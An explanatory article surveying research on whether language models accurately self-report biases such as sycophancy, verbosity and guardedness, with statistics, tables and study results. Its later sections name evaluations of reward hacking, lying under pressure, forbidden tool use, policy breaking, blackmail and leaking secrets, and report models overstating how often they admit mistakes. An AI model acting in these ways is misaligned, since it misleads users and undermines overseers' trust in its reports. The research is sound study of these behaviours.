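# How accurately language models describe their own biases and quirks

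## What models say about themselves and how accuracy is measured

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily answer questions about their own habits, such as whether they flatter people, write too much or lean to the political left. These answers are called self-reports, and they can take the form of free text, a rating on a scale or a predicted rate. A self-report is accurate if it matches the model's measured behavior, meaning how often or how strongly the model shows the tendency when someone tests it or observes it at work.

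In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, how many times out of 100 it would abandon a correct exam answer if the user insisted that a different option was right. It answered 0 for every academic subject they named. This prediction can be checked without knowing how the model works internally. They gave it 20 multiple-choice questions per subject, had a user object after each answer, and counted how many of its correct answers it abandoned. The rates varied by subject and were not all zero.

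### Why a model need not know its own habits

A model can pick up habits at any stage of training. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with a set manner, usually by training it first to imitate example answers and then to give answers that people prefer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through training and found that their scores on tests of flattery and agreement after the imitation stage were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested already gave weight to a claim placed in its prompt right after pretraining, but that the habit of dropping a stated answer because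 the user objects arose mainly in post-training.

Training does not give a model a record of its own behavior, such as how often it gave in. Blandfort and Pawar point out that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. They also suggest that a rate over many conversations exists only as a disposition in the weights and is not present in any single run of the network. Pretraining does include a great deal of text about AI assistants in general, so a model can give a sensible answer about itself by describing the typical assistant. Prediction tests suggest that models mostly do this. This does not rule out self-knowledge, but the accuracy of a model's self-description has to be demonstrated.

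The idea that a confident self-report can rest on a general theory predates language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people explaining their own judgments often rely on shared beliefs about what plausibly causes what, rather than on memory of the process. In one of their studies, shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Virtually all of them denied that position had affected their choice.

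### Four tendencies and their tests

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. A common way to measure it is the pushback test above, which produces a flip rate, the share of correct answers that a model abandons. Other tests give different results. Yang and colleagues also counted how often a model sided with an opinion the user had just voiced, and the finished version of one small model, SmolLM3, scored 43% on pushback and 92% on opinions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared eleven leading models under two forms of pushback and found that their ranking when the user states an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user merely challenges the answer. Yao and colleagues stress that a flip rate also mixes how far the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. A model's claim that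 it rarely gives in to users therefore can't be checked until someone specifies the kind of giving in.

Verbosity, or writing at greater length than the request calls for, can be measured by counting words. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) warns that reported totals can combine a model's reasoning with its final answer, so researchers have to specify which text they count. The alternative is to have people or language models rate verbosity, but their ratings reflect more than length. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found that word count correlated 0.44 with human ratings of verbosity and 0.87 with ratings by LLM judges, which are language models used to rate the outputs of models.

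Position bias is the tendency to favor an option because of where it appears in a list or comparison. Researchers measure it by showing a model the same two options in both orders and counting how often it picks the same position instead of the same option. Studies of other tendencies also swap the order as a precaution. Blandfort and Pawar reverse it in half the runs of any question that asks a model to compare two things, so that a preference for "A" is not mistaken for an opinion about the options.

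Political lean is a tendency to favor one political side. Researchers usually measure it by giving the model opinion-poll questions or an online quiz such as the Political Compass and placing its answers on a left–right scale. In *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, Pikuliak (2024) objects that the Political Compass has no known scientific backing, that it includes items on astrology and abstract art, and that the answers a model selects may not reflect what it writes elsewhere. The quiz is also a limited check on self-reports because it is itself a questionnaire. If a model says "I lean slightly left" and gets a left-leaning score, the match shows only that two sets of its stated answers agree.

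### Order and level

A model that predicts its own rate of some behavior in several situations can rank the situations correctly but get the rates wrong. For example, it might correctly predict that it gives in more often on law than on physics, but predict a rate of 5% when the true rate is 30%. It can also get the average about right while failing to predict which situations have the highest rates.

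The usual measure of order is the Pearson correlation, r:

r = covariance of predicted and measured rates / (standard deviation of predicted rates × standard deviation of measured rates)

The correlation r runs from +1, when the two sets of rates rise and fall together along a straight line, through 0 to −1, when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Adding ten points to every prediction, or halving them all, leaves r unchanged. If a model gives the same number every time, as Llama did, r is undefined because the predictions don't vary. Blandfort and Pawar score such answers as zero because they contain no ordering.

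Two averages measure how far a model's predicted levels are from the measured ones. Mean absolute error is the average size of the error, or the mean of |predicted − measured|. Signed bias is the mean of (predicted − measured), so a negative value means that the model understates on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed bias but not in the mean absolute error.

Studies that look alike can also test different things, because they compute correlations across different sets of points. Blandfort and Pawar correlate across situations within one model, to test whether the model can forecast the subjects on which it gives way most. Contreras correlates across 25 models, with one point per model, to test whether the models that describe themselves as wordy also strike readers as wordy. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, rerun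 a single model under about 54 settings, varying the randomness of its word choice, the random seed and its standing instructions. They test whether the model's behavior shifts along with its self-report from one setting to the next.

These results can differ. A model might identify law as its weak subject and still be very poor at judging how it compares with other models. A company choosing between two assistants needs the comparison across models, while a tester deciding where to probe one assistant needs the comparison across situations. Agreement across settings shows that a model's self-descriptions vary with its behavior, but the descriptions could still be far too flattering in every setting.

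### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Two models, A and B, face pushback on four topics, and both make the same predictions about themselves.

| Topic | A gives in (measured) | B gives in (measured) | Both predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 15% |

The correlation is +1 for A, whose predicted rate rises exactly where its actual rate does, and −1 for B. Both models give in 25% of the time on average and predict 7.5%, so the signed bias is −17.5 percentage points for each. A comparison across models using these averages would find no difference between them. Mean absolute error differs slightly, at 17.5 points for A and 20 for B, because B overestimates its rate on topic 4. That error partly offsets B's underestimates in the signed bias but not in the absolute error.

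Model A understates its weak spots but ranks them perfectly. Comparing it with model B shows that this ranking isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because both models gave the same list and it happened to fit A.

### What a claim of self-knowledge has to beat

A model's predictions about itself should at least beat random guessing. Four topics can be ordered in 24 ways, so a model that shuffled those four predictions at random would score a perfect +1 about 4% of the time, and someone who tests enough models on enough short lists will find a few perfect scores by luck. Real studies use more situations, though not always many. Blandfort and Pawar score between 7 and 33 per model on each test. Pikuliak also compared political quiz scores with chance, by simulating 1,000 test-takers who answered the Political Compass at random. He could not rule out random scores for most of the language models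 that Feng and colleagues had placed on the compass in 2023.

The next control is to ask the model the same question about capable AI agents in general instead of itself (the generic-agent question). If A also predicts 0, 5, 10 and 15% for AI agents in general, its forecast isn't evidence that A knows anything specific to itself, even if the forecast fits well. Llama's 0% fails this control because Llama also gave 0% for a capable AI assistant. The control works only if the situation and the information supplied stay the same and only the subject of the question changes.

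Comparing other models' answers with A's behavior reveals what happened in the example. B's predictions about B fit A's behavior at +1, exactly as well as A's own predictions do. Researchers summarize this comparison as the self-advantage, which is how much better models' answers fit their own behavior than other models' behavior. It has to be calculated in both directions. A's answers alone fit A at +1 and B at −1, which looks like a very large advantage. Across both models, though, the average fit is 0 for a model's own behavior and 0 for the other model's behavior, so the self-advantage is 0.

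Finally, the cross-model mean predicts a model's behavior from the average measured behavior of the other models in a study, without asking the model anything. Some situations cause problems for nearly every assistant, so a good self-prediction might reflect only a sense of which topics are hard. If the example included three more invented models that behaved just like A, the average of the other four models would rank A's topics perfectly. Blandfort and Pawar use the mean to separate shared behavior from behavior peculiar to one model, then test whether a self-report adds anything to the mean's prediction. This is fairer than requiring every self-report to beat the mean, which has the large advantage of using measurements from a whole pool of models. Even a self-report that adds something doesn't prove self-knowledge, because the model may simply have read the test questions well.

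### Allowing for noise

Measured behavior is an estimate. If each rate in the invented example came from 20 questions, chance would typically shift it by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the topics are only 10 points apart. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured rates that reflects real differences, and for A it would be about 0.66. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that even a perfect predictor could expect to reach, given the random error in the measured rates. It is the square root of reliability, or about 0.81 for A. With 200 questions per topic, the ceiling rises to about 0.97.

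To estimate the ceiling, Blandfort and Pawar simulate 300 pairs of repeat measurements from each model's observed rates and sample sizes. The average agreement within pairs is the reliability, and its square root is the ceiling. They drop any combination of model and test with reliability below 0.5, because error there outweighs signal and a low correlation would be uninformative.

The ceiling also helps to show how much there is for a model to know about itself. If c is the ceiling and r is the correlation between a model's behavior and the cross-model mean, then 1 − (r/c)² estimates the share of reliable variation that other models' behavior does not explain. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this share at about 0.04 for accuracy on exam subjects, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, and at up to about 0.97 for tests of whether a model acting as an airline agent breaks company policy.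 A model's failure to predict its own behavior is therefore weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge on the exam, but much stronger evidence on the airline task.

Self-reports can be noisy as well, since the same model may give different answers on different occasions. A standard correction allows for error on both sides:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Contreras's verbosity result shows the effect of correcting for measurement error. Self-reported verbosity correlated 0.40 with human ratings across the 25 models, but with so few models the 95% interval was wide, from −0.18 to +0.70. The self-reports barely changed between repeated runs, but the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which by itself limits the attainable correlation to about 0.56. After correction, the 0.40 becomes 0.71, an estimate of how closely the two measures would agree if both were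 free of error. The correction also increases the uncertainty, and it doesn't make the questionnaire better at predicting the ratings people actually gave, with which the correlation is still 0.40.

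## Questionnaire answers compared with observed behavior

Questionnaires are the easiest way to collect self-reports from many models. Between 2025 and 2026, researchers moved from scales written for people to statements about chatbot habits, and then to multiple-choice options describing the same behaviors they counted. Each change removed one possible explanation for why models' answers matched their behavior poorly.

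### Personality scales written for people

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave two standard psychological questionnaires to twelve post-trained models, ranging from a small Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the other questionnaire measures self-regulation, or control over one's own goals and impulses. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three short system prompts and three randomness settings.

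The same models then did tasks that psychologists use to study these traits in people. In a card game, they were told that a bad card would end the round and chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. In a test of stereotyping, they assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups. One measure of honesty compared a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, and another compared it with the model's confidence on a second look. For sycophancy, Han and colleagues recorded a model's yes-or-no answer to a moral dilemma, then posed the dilemma again with a user who favored the opposite answer and measured how often the model reversed its own. The dilemmas had no objectively correct answer, so this score doesn't show how often a model would abandon a correct one.

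Han and colleagues tested, for each model and task, whether self-rated traits predicted behavior in the direction found in people. For most pairs of trait and task, they took the expected direction from research on people. Agreeable people tend to conform more, for example, so a model that rates itself as more agreeable should reverse more of its answers. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Of the twelve models, only Qwen3 235B had an overall agreement with the human pattern (82%) that was clearly above chance.

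The link between agreeableness and sycophancy was especially unstable. Models that rated themselves as more agreeable were significantly less sycophantic among the six small models but significantly more sycophantic among the six large ones, and the two measures had no reliable relationship across all twelve. Han and colleagues also tried to change both measures by telling models to play an agreeable character. Self-rated agreeableness rose strongly under all three styles of instruction, but the effect on sycophancy was weak and depended on the style.

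The version of *The Personality Illusion* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning keeps these conclusions. The 18 models in its summary include six that had not gone through post-training and took only the personality questionnaires.

These results are better evidence about personality than about self-knowledge. They contradict the assumption that traits organize a model's behavior the way they organize a person's. But the Big Five Inventory has no questions about whether a model gives in to users, so a model could rate itself agreeable and hold firm on every dilemma without contradicting its answers. The test of each model also relied on differences between its 27 runs, and some models' self-ratings barely varied.

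According to Contreras, a gap measured with the Big Five could mean either that models' self-reports are uninformative or that human trait words don't describe how models differ. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to ask models about their intention to do one specific thing, which a later section covers. Contreras instead replaced the human traits with statements about what chatbots do.

### Statements written for language models

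Contreras began with twelve tendencies that AI researchers had reported as varying between models, including sycophantic agreement, needless refusal, unrequested detail and hedging. The 300-item questionnaire has twenty statements for each tendency, which models rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and five short scenarios with four possible responses. The statements describe observable behavior, and Contreras tried to word them without blame, because models uniformly disagree when agreeing would mean admitting that they do something "unnecessarily". An item on refusals therefore refers to declining requests "that others might consider acceptable". In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

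Contreras then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. It yielded five groups, called factors, and kept 100 of the 240 statements.

| Factor | Statements | A high score is meant to describe a model that |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | adapts to the user, structures its answers and engages |
| Deference | 26 | stays within the request and withholds its own judgment |
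| Guardedness | 16 | declines ambiguous requests and errs toward caution |
| Boldness | 10 | is original, confident and willing to express opinions |
| Verbosity | 19 | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help |

The scales' names fit their statements only loosely. In the published scoring key, agreeing with any guardedness, boldness or verbosity statement raises a model's score on that scale, while disagreeing with any responsiveness or deference statement does the same. A model gains responsiveness points by disagreeing that it treats instructions as a starting point, and gains more by disagreeing that it follows them exactly. A model that tends to agree with statements regardless of their content would score as guarded, bold and verbose but neither responsive nor deferential. Contreras acknowledges that this tendency may inflate the scales' consistency. It could also weaken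 their connection to behavior.

Deference is the factor closest to sycophancy, although it also covers a general tendency to stay within the user's framing. Its scores are of little use here because all 25 models scored below 2 on the 5-point scale, differing only in how firmly they rejected a deferential description of themselves.

### Reliable answers that need not be true

A questionnaire is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects what it is meant to measure. Contreras's scales are very reliable. When he split the 30 runs into two halves, the models' scores in the two halves correlated at 0.965 or higher. Ratings of the statements within each factor were also consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of such consistency) of at least 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

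Reliability does not show that the answers are true, because a model that gave the same false description of itself every time would be perfectly reliable. The scenario items covered the same twelve tendencies as the statements, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. At least one format was therefore a poor guide to how the models differ.

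To test validity, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the style of casual messages, four for each factor. In one, the user asks for a thriller scene about obtaining a fake driver's license, which could lead a cautious model to hold back. In another, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner, and in a third, the user asks how a crocodile differs from an alligator. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 2,500 responses.

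A group of 151 people rated 300 of these responses, giving each model a median of 37 ratings. For guardedness, they rated how strongly they agreed that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked", and each of the other factors had a similar statement. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 responses on the same statements, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

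| Factor | Self-report and people | People and LLM judges | Self-report and LLM judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | −0.11 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.13 | |

Self-reports had a mean correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings can't explain this. People and LLM judges, rating separately, agreed at 0.51 on average, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. Given the reliability of the ratings, a perfect questionnaire could have reached correlations of about 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor.

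### Guardedness and the case of Llama 4 Maverick

Guardedness is the most telling failure because people's ratings of it were more reliable than for the other four traits and agreed most closely with the judges' ratings. Even so, people's ratings had a slightly negative correlation with the models' self-reports.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average of the 25 models in Contreras's study, but people rated it the second most guarded. Measured in standard deviations from the average, its self-rating was −0.32, people's rating was +1.92, and the LLM judges' rating was +1.07. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash erred in the opposite direction. It gave itself the highest guardedness score of all, 4.67 out of 5, while people rated it 1.38 standard deviations below average. Someone who used the questionnaire to avoid an overcautious assistant would have picked Llama over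 Gemini, even though people rated Llama as more guarded.

However, Llama did not claim to be unusually open. It described itself much as the average model did, and no item asked it to compare itself with others. A correlation across models assumes that they all use the 5-point scale the same way. If one model answers "4" for a degree of caution that another would call "3", both can describe themselves sensibly and still be ranked in the wrong order. Such differences limit what the result shows about any one model's self-knowledge, but they don't make the questionnaire more useful for comparing models.

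The evidence on guardedness is also uncertain. On the four prompts written to test it, self-reports correlated 0.35 with human ratings, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. That subset contains only six to nine ratings per model on average, so Contreras treats the correlation as a lead for later work. An earlier version of the study reported a positive correlation across all the prompts, but this came from a scoring error that averaged statements pointing in opposite directions. Self-reported guardedness also correlated 0.39 with the number of phrases such as "I can't" in the responses, but people tended to rate models that used more of these phrases as less guarded, which suggests that the count measured polite wording rather than caution.

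### Verbosity, the partial exception

Self-reported verbosity correlated 0.40 with human ratings, though the interval includes zero. It correlated only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.47. Most of the verbosity statements concern additions such as caveats, background and offers to continue, and a short answer can include many of these. Among countable features, self-reports correlated most strongly with offers of further help, at 0.35, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

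Some evidence suggests that models' questionnaire answers about verbosity are related to their observed verbosity. When Contreras computed the correlation separately for each of the 20 prompts, it was positive for 13 of them and averaged 0.22, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.008). No other factor passed this test.

However, much of the overall correlation comes from one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, which rated itself 3.7 standard deviations below the average for verbosity and which people also rated the least verbose of the 25. In the per-model scores Contreras published, the correlation is 0.35 for all 25 models, slightly below the reported 0.40, and about 0.11 without Nano. The questionnaire answers therefore distinguished one unusually terse model but barely predicted how verbose people found the other 24. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance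 of detecting a true correlation of 0.40.

### Why LLM judges may seem to confirm self-reports

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who checked this scale only against LLM judges would probably conclude that it worked.

Contreras suggests that post-training gives models a shared idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. One model may use that idea to describe itself and another may use it to rate a response, while people judge responses by a different standard. Length, formatting and exclamation marks do not explain the agreement between self-reports and model judges, since the correlation rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for them.

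The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is itself uncertain. A test for comparing two such correlations gave p = 0.042, which would not survive a correction for having five factors to choose from. Contreras also tried a stricter test. Suppose that a single quality, real responsiveness, lies behind all three sets of scores, and that self-reports, people's ratings and judges' ratings reflect it with strengths a, b and c, each between 0 and 1. Then:

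self-report and people = a × b

self-report and judges = a × c

people and judges = b × c

Multiplying the second and third correlations gives a × b × c², which can't exceed a × b. The correlation between self-reports and people should therefore be at least as large as that product, about 0.32. The observed value was 0.18, which is 0.14 lower. But the interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to +0.07, which includes zero, so a single shared quality remains possible.

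Noise also explains part of the gap between the human and judge correlations, since people rated only 300 responses and the judges rated 2,500. Correcting for unreliability raises the human correlation from 0.18 to 0.26, still about half the figure for the judges. A model can also score well on the responsiveness scale by rejecting all 29 statements, so the self-reports and judges' ratings may correlate because of something other than responsiveness. Researchers who use LLM judges to validate self-reports should therefore check a sample of the judges' ratings against human ratings.

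### Asking agents about their working habits

In Contreras's study, the questionnaire and the ratings used different wording. For example, a model could rate itself on refusing ambiguous requests, while people rated whether it had held back on a particular question. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same descriptions for the questionnaire and the ratings.

One study examined how AI agents carry out everyday work. It used 408 records of eight models doing tasks such as explaining how to limit a child's tablet use to draw up a list of 23 habits, each with three to five possible forms. For example, an agent may ask the user questions before its first full answer, after it, both or never. Other habits concern searching the web, checking results and correcting errors.

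Eighteen models then carried out 86 new tasks three times each. They could search the web, run code and ask questions, and another language model played the user. For each habit, an LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, assigned each record to one form. On a sample that three people had also labeled, the judge agreed with the majority label 83.5% of the time.

Song and colleagues built a profile of each model from half the tasks and compared it with profiles built from the other half. The closest profile belonged to the same model 89.9% of the time, so the models had stable, distinctive habits that a self-report could have captured.

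Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about each habit. The options were the same forms the judge had used, and the models were instructed to report what they usually do, not what an ideal assistant should do. Song and colleagues asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, then checked whether the form a model chose most often was also the form it showed most often.

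The models' questionnaire answers matched their observed behavior for 50.9% of habits. Random answers would have matched for 33.3%, so the self-reports contained some information. But each model's answers also matched the habits of the other 13 models 48.7% of the time. On average, a model's answers matched its own habits 2.2 percentage points more often than those of the other models, a difference of about half a habit out of 23.

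The models' answers about personalization were accurate but not specific to each model. In all 140 answers, the models said they use the details a user provides to shape their response. They used those details 95.9% of the time, which makes this one of the most accurate self-reports in the study. The same answer would have described almost any other model in the pool just as accurately.

### Why random answers got a higher similarity score

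Song and colleagues also compared the full spread of answers with the full spread of behavior. Their similarity score adds up the overlap between the two sets of percentages, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Self-reports averaged 0.479, lower than the 0.581 average for random answers, mostly because of how the score works.

Suppose an agent asks questions before its first answer in 50% of tasks, after it in 30%, and never in 20%. If it is asked ten times to name its usual habit and reports it correctly, it will choose "before" every time. Those answers overlap with its behavior by only 0.50. Answers spread evenly over the three options would overlap by 0.33 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.83, even though they use no information about the agent.

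Actual answers were similarly concentrated. In the four open models for which Song and colleagues report figures, the favorite option took 86.6% of the answers on average, while the most common behavior made up 59.5% of the records. A model that always named its true most common habit would therefore have scored about 0.595, barely above the average for guessing. This is because the score suits a question about how often each behavior occurs, but the models were answering a question about which behavior is typical.

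Comparing a model's answers with both its own behavior and other models' behavior avoids this problem, because the answers are equally concentrated in every comparison. The similarity was 0.479 for the model's own behavior and 0.476 for the others'. The two measures give different results on random guessing, but both show that self-reports were hardly specific to the model that gave them.

The same four open models described their habits no more accurately when the options were hidden. Song and colleagues gave each model only the question and measured how likely it was to continue with each description. The most likely description matched the model's most common behavior for 28.3% of habits, compared with 45.7% when the models chose from a list. The likelihood measure was sensitive to the length of the descriptions, so its poor result alone is not strong evidence.

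### Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and the rest

The advantage is small on average but varies widely between models. For eight of the 14 models, the table shows how often a model's answers matched its own most common habits and how often they matched those of the other 13.

| Model | Own behavior | Other models' behavior | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.5% | 31.8% | +24.7 |
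| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.6% | 51.8% | +17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.2% | 54.8% | +10.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.2% | 60.9% | +4.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.8% | 47.8% | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.5% | 45.2% | −1.7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 43.5% | 52.5% | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.8% | 46.2% | −11.4 |

Seven of the fourteen models had a positive difference, six had a negative one and GPT-OSS had none. Opus 5 and Terra might have some self-knowledge that the others lack, but 23 habits are too few to establish it. Each habit counts for 4.3 points, so Opus 5's advantage amounts to fewer than six habits and Terra's to about four. If the habits were independent, chance would typically shift a match rate of 56.5% by about 10 points in either direction. Song and colleagues report no test or interval for the individual models. Opus 5 and Terra also had the highest differences of the fourteen, and the highest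 results in any group tend to be partly due to luck. Haiku's difference of −11.4 points also suggests how much chance can affect these results, since it is implausible that Haiku has better knowledge of other models than of itself.

The figures for individual models also cover only one direction of the self-advantage, because they don't include how well other models' answers fit Opus 5's behavior. At least one of Opus 5's matches came from an answer that every model gave. All fourteen said every time that they explain the problem and offer an alternative when a user's requirements conflict. Opus 5 did this in about 75% of applicable cases, but GPT-OSS did so in only about 9%.

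Stock answers can't fully explain the result for Opus 5. Its answers about itself fit the other models worse than any other model's answers did, so at least some of them were unusual. Opus 5 is therefore a good candidate for a follow-up that tests more habits and makes the comparison in both directions.

### Errors that flatter and errors that don't

The models' most common answers were sometimes far from their actual behavior. The table lists some of the largest errors and a few answers that were close. Both columns give averages over the fourteen models.

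| What models said they do | Share of answers | Share of observed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Use the user's details to shape the response | 100% | 95.9% |
| Explain conflicting requirements and offer an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
| Admit a mistake explicitly when correcting it | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Ask the user questions both before and after the first full answer | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Present a first result without visibly checking it | 75.7% | 59.6% |
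| Apply a user's requirement in some versions but not in others | 67.9% | 27.4% |
| Give detailed reasons for a result | 64.3% | 62.7% |

Admitting mistakes is the clearest case in which the models' self-descriptions were more favorable than their behavior. It was the most common self-description for all fourteen models (tied with another answer for one), but the most common behavior for only one. This matters to anyone supervising an agent, because if the agent revises its work without identifying the error, the user has to find out whether the same error affected anything else.

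Models underrated how well they keep to a user's requirements. In 67.9% of answers, they said that they apply a requirement in some versions and drop or alter it in others, even though they could have said that every later version preserves all the requirements. They applied requirements inconsistently in this way in only 27.4% of the observed cases. They also said fairly often that they present results without checking them, which was more justified.

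Song and colleagues therefore do not claim that models have a general bias toward flattering answers, and they note that they judged which answers were flattering only after seeing the results. A model's admission of a fault needs checking as much as its favorable claims do. The admission of the overreported fault was less accurate than several of the favorable claims, though readers may be inclined to believe an admission because it seems to go against the speaker's interest.

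### What a questionnaire can and cannot show

A questionnaire can show whether a model describes itself consistently and whether a description is too general to distinguish one model from another. If researchers have also measured the habit being described, they can check whether the description is true. These results help people decide whether to rely on a model's account of itself, and they don't depend on any theory of where the account comes from.

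None of these studies included the generic-agent question, so even a good match between answers and behavior would not show self-knowledge. Song and colleagues came closest to such a control by comparing each set of answers with other models' behavior. Their questionnaire may still have encouraged generic answers, because its questions referred to what "the assistant" does, even though the system message referred to the model's own behavior.

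A poor match can also arise because the questionnaire doesn't specify the situations in which the model will be tested. The models in Song and colleagues' study had to describe their habits across "diverse open-ended agent tasks" without seeing the 86 tasks or knowing what kind of user they would face. An agent's use of code depends heavily on what it is asked to do, so a model's description could be accurate for one mix of tasks and wrong for another. Contreras's models also rated their "typical behavior" without knowing what the 20 test prompts would be like. A fairer test would describe the exact situation to the model and ask how often it would act a certain way, instead of asking what it typically does.

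## Prediction tests that separate self-knowledge from general knowledge of AI

Blandfort and Pawar ran this fairer test on a large scale. They described specific situations to a model, asked how often it would act a certain way in each, and compared its predictions with its measured rates. They then repeated this with more information, and each time checked whether a predictor with no special knowledge of the model did just as well.

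| Evaluation | Behavior counted | Situations compared |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Answering an exam question correctly | Exam subjects |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer when the user insists on another | Exam subjects |
| Reward hacking | Picking a wrong option because it earns more points | Exam subjects |
| DiscrimEval | Favoring or disfavoring applicants for loans, jobs or parole by age, sex or race | Decision topics and demographic groups |
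| MASK | Lying under pressure about something the model otherwise affirms | Topics and styles of pressure |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool as pressure mounts | Work tasks |
| Airline policy | Making a booking change that company policy forbids | Customer requests |
| Airline handoff | Passing the customer to a human agent | Customer requests |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting a person die | Goals and threats |

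The two airline tests score the same conversations from τ²-bench, a public benchmark. The model is given a 1,300-word policy and talks to a simulated customer who keeps demanding something the policy forbids. The model's tools don't enforce the policy, so the forbidden change goes through if the model tries to make it.

Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 Nano. They tested the other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, once with step-by-step reasoning off and once with it set to low, for twelve entries in total. The fifteen prediction methods ranged from asking the model directly to using only other models' behavior.

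For eight of the evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar used some of the situations to choose each method's wording and settings. They then wrote down what they expected to find and scored the methods once on the rest. They did no tuning on agentic misalignment and instead used settings chosen on the other evaluations. The average correlations below cover 93 combinations of model and evaluation, after they dropped 15 in which the behavior never varied or the measurements were too noisy.

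### One case: Llama 3.3 70B on sycophancy

When Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama only a description of the exchange, it predicted a sycophancy rate of 0% for every exam subject, so its predictions didn't rank the subjects.

Next, they showed Llama the actual exam questions together with the user's objection and asked it to predict its outcome on each. They averaged these predictions within each subject, and the resulting rates correlated at only 0.20 with Llama's measured rates.

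The cross-model mean, which doesn't involve asking Llama anything, correlated at 0.37 with Llama's behavior, so some of the subjects that weakened other models also weakened Llama.

A single case like this proves little. With 23 held-out subjects, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.2, more than the difference between these two predictors. The argument depends on whether the same pattern appears across many models and behaviors.

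### How much there is for a model to know

Poor self-prediction is stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge when more of a model's behavior is specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar calculate this model-specific share as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between a model's behavior and the cross-model mean and c is the noise ceiling.

On exam accuracy, r averaged 0.83. If c were 0.85 (a figure chosen here for illustration), the share would be 1 − (0.83/0.85)², or about 0.05, close to Blandfort and Pawar's estimate of 0.04. On the airline policy test, r averaged −0.09, and the estimated share was 0.97. Knowing which requests led other models to break the rules barely helped predict which ones would lead a given model to break them.

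The other evaluations fell between these two, with shares of about 0.10 for reward hacking, 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.69 for airline handoffs and 0.76 for DiscrimEval. Sycophancy and MASK were also in this range.

These shares are upper limits on possible self-knowledge, since a model could have a stable pattern of behavior that it cannot report. The highest shares, from the airline tests, are also the least certain. Those tests had only seven held-out situations per model, and on the airline policy test the correlation between the cross-model mean and behavior fell from 0.32 in the tuning situations to −0.09 in the held-out ones. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the shares to rank the evaluations, not as exact amounts.

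### What more information adds

The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates at each level of information. The column for other models averages their self-reports, and the last column gives the result for Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst.

| Information given | Model about itself | Generic-agent question | Other models about themselves | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
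| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | |
| Measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | | | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | |

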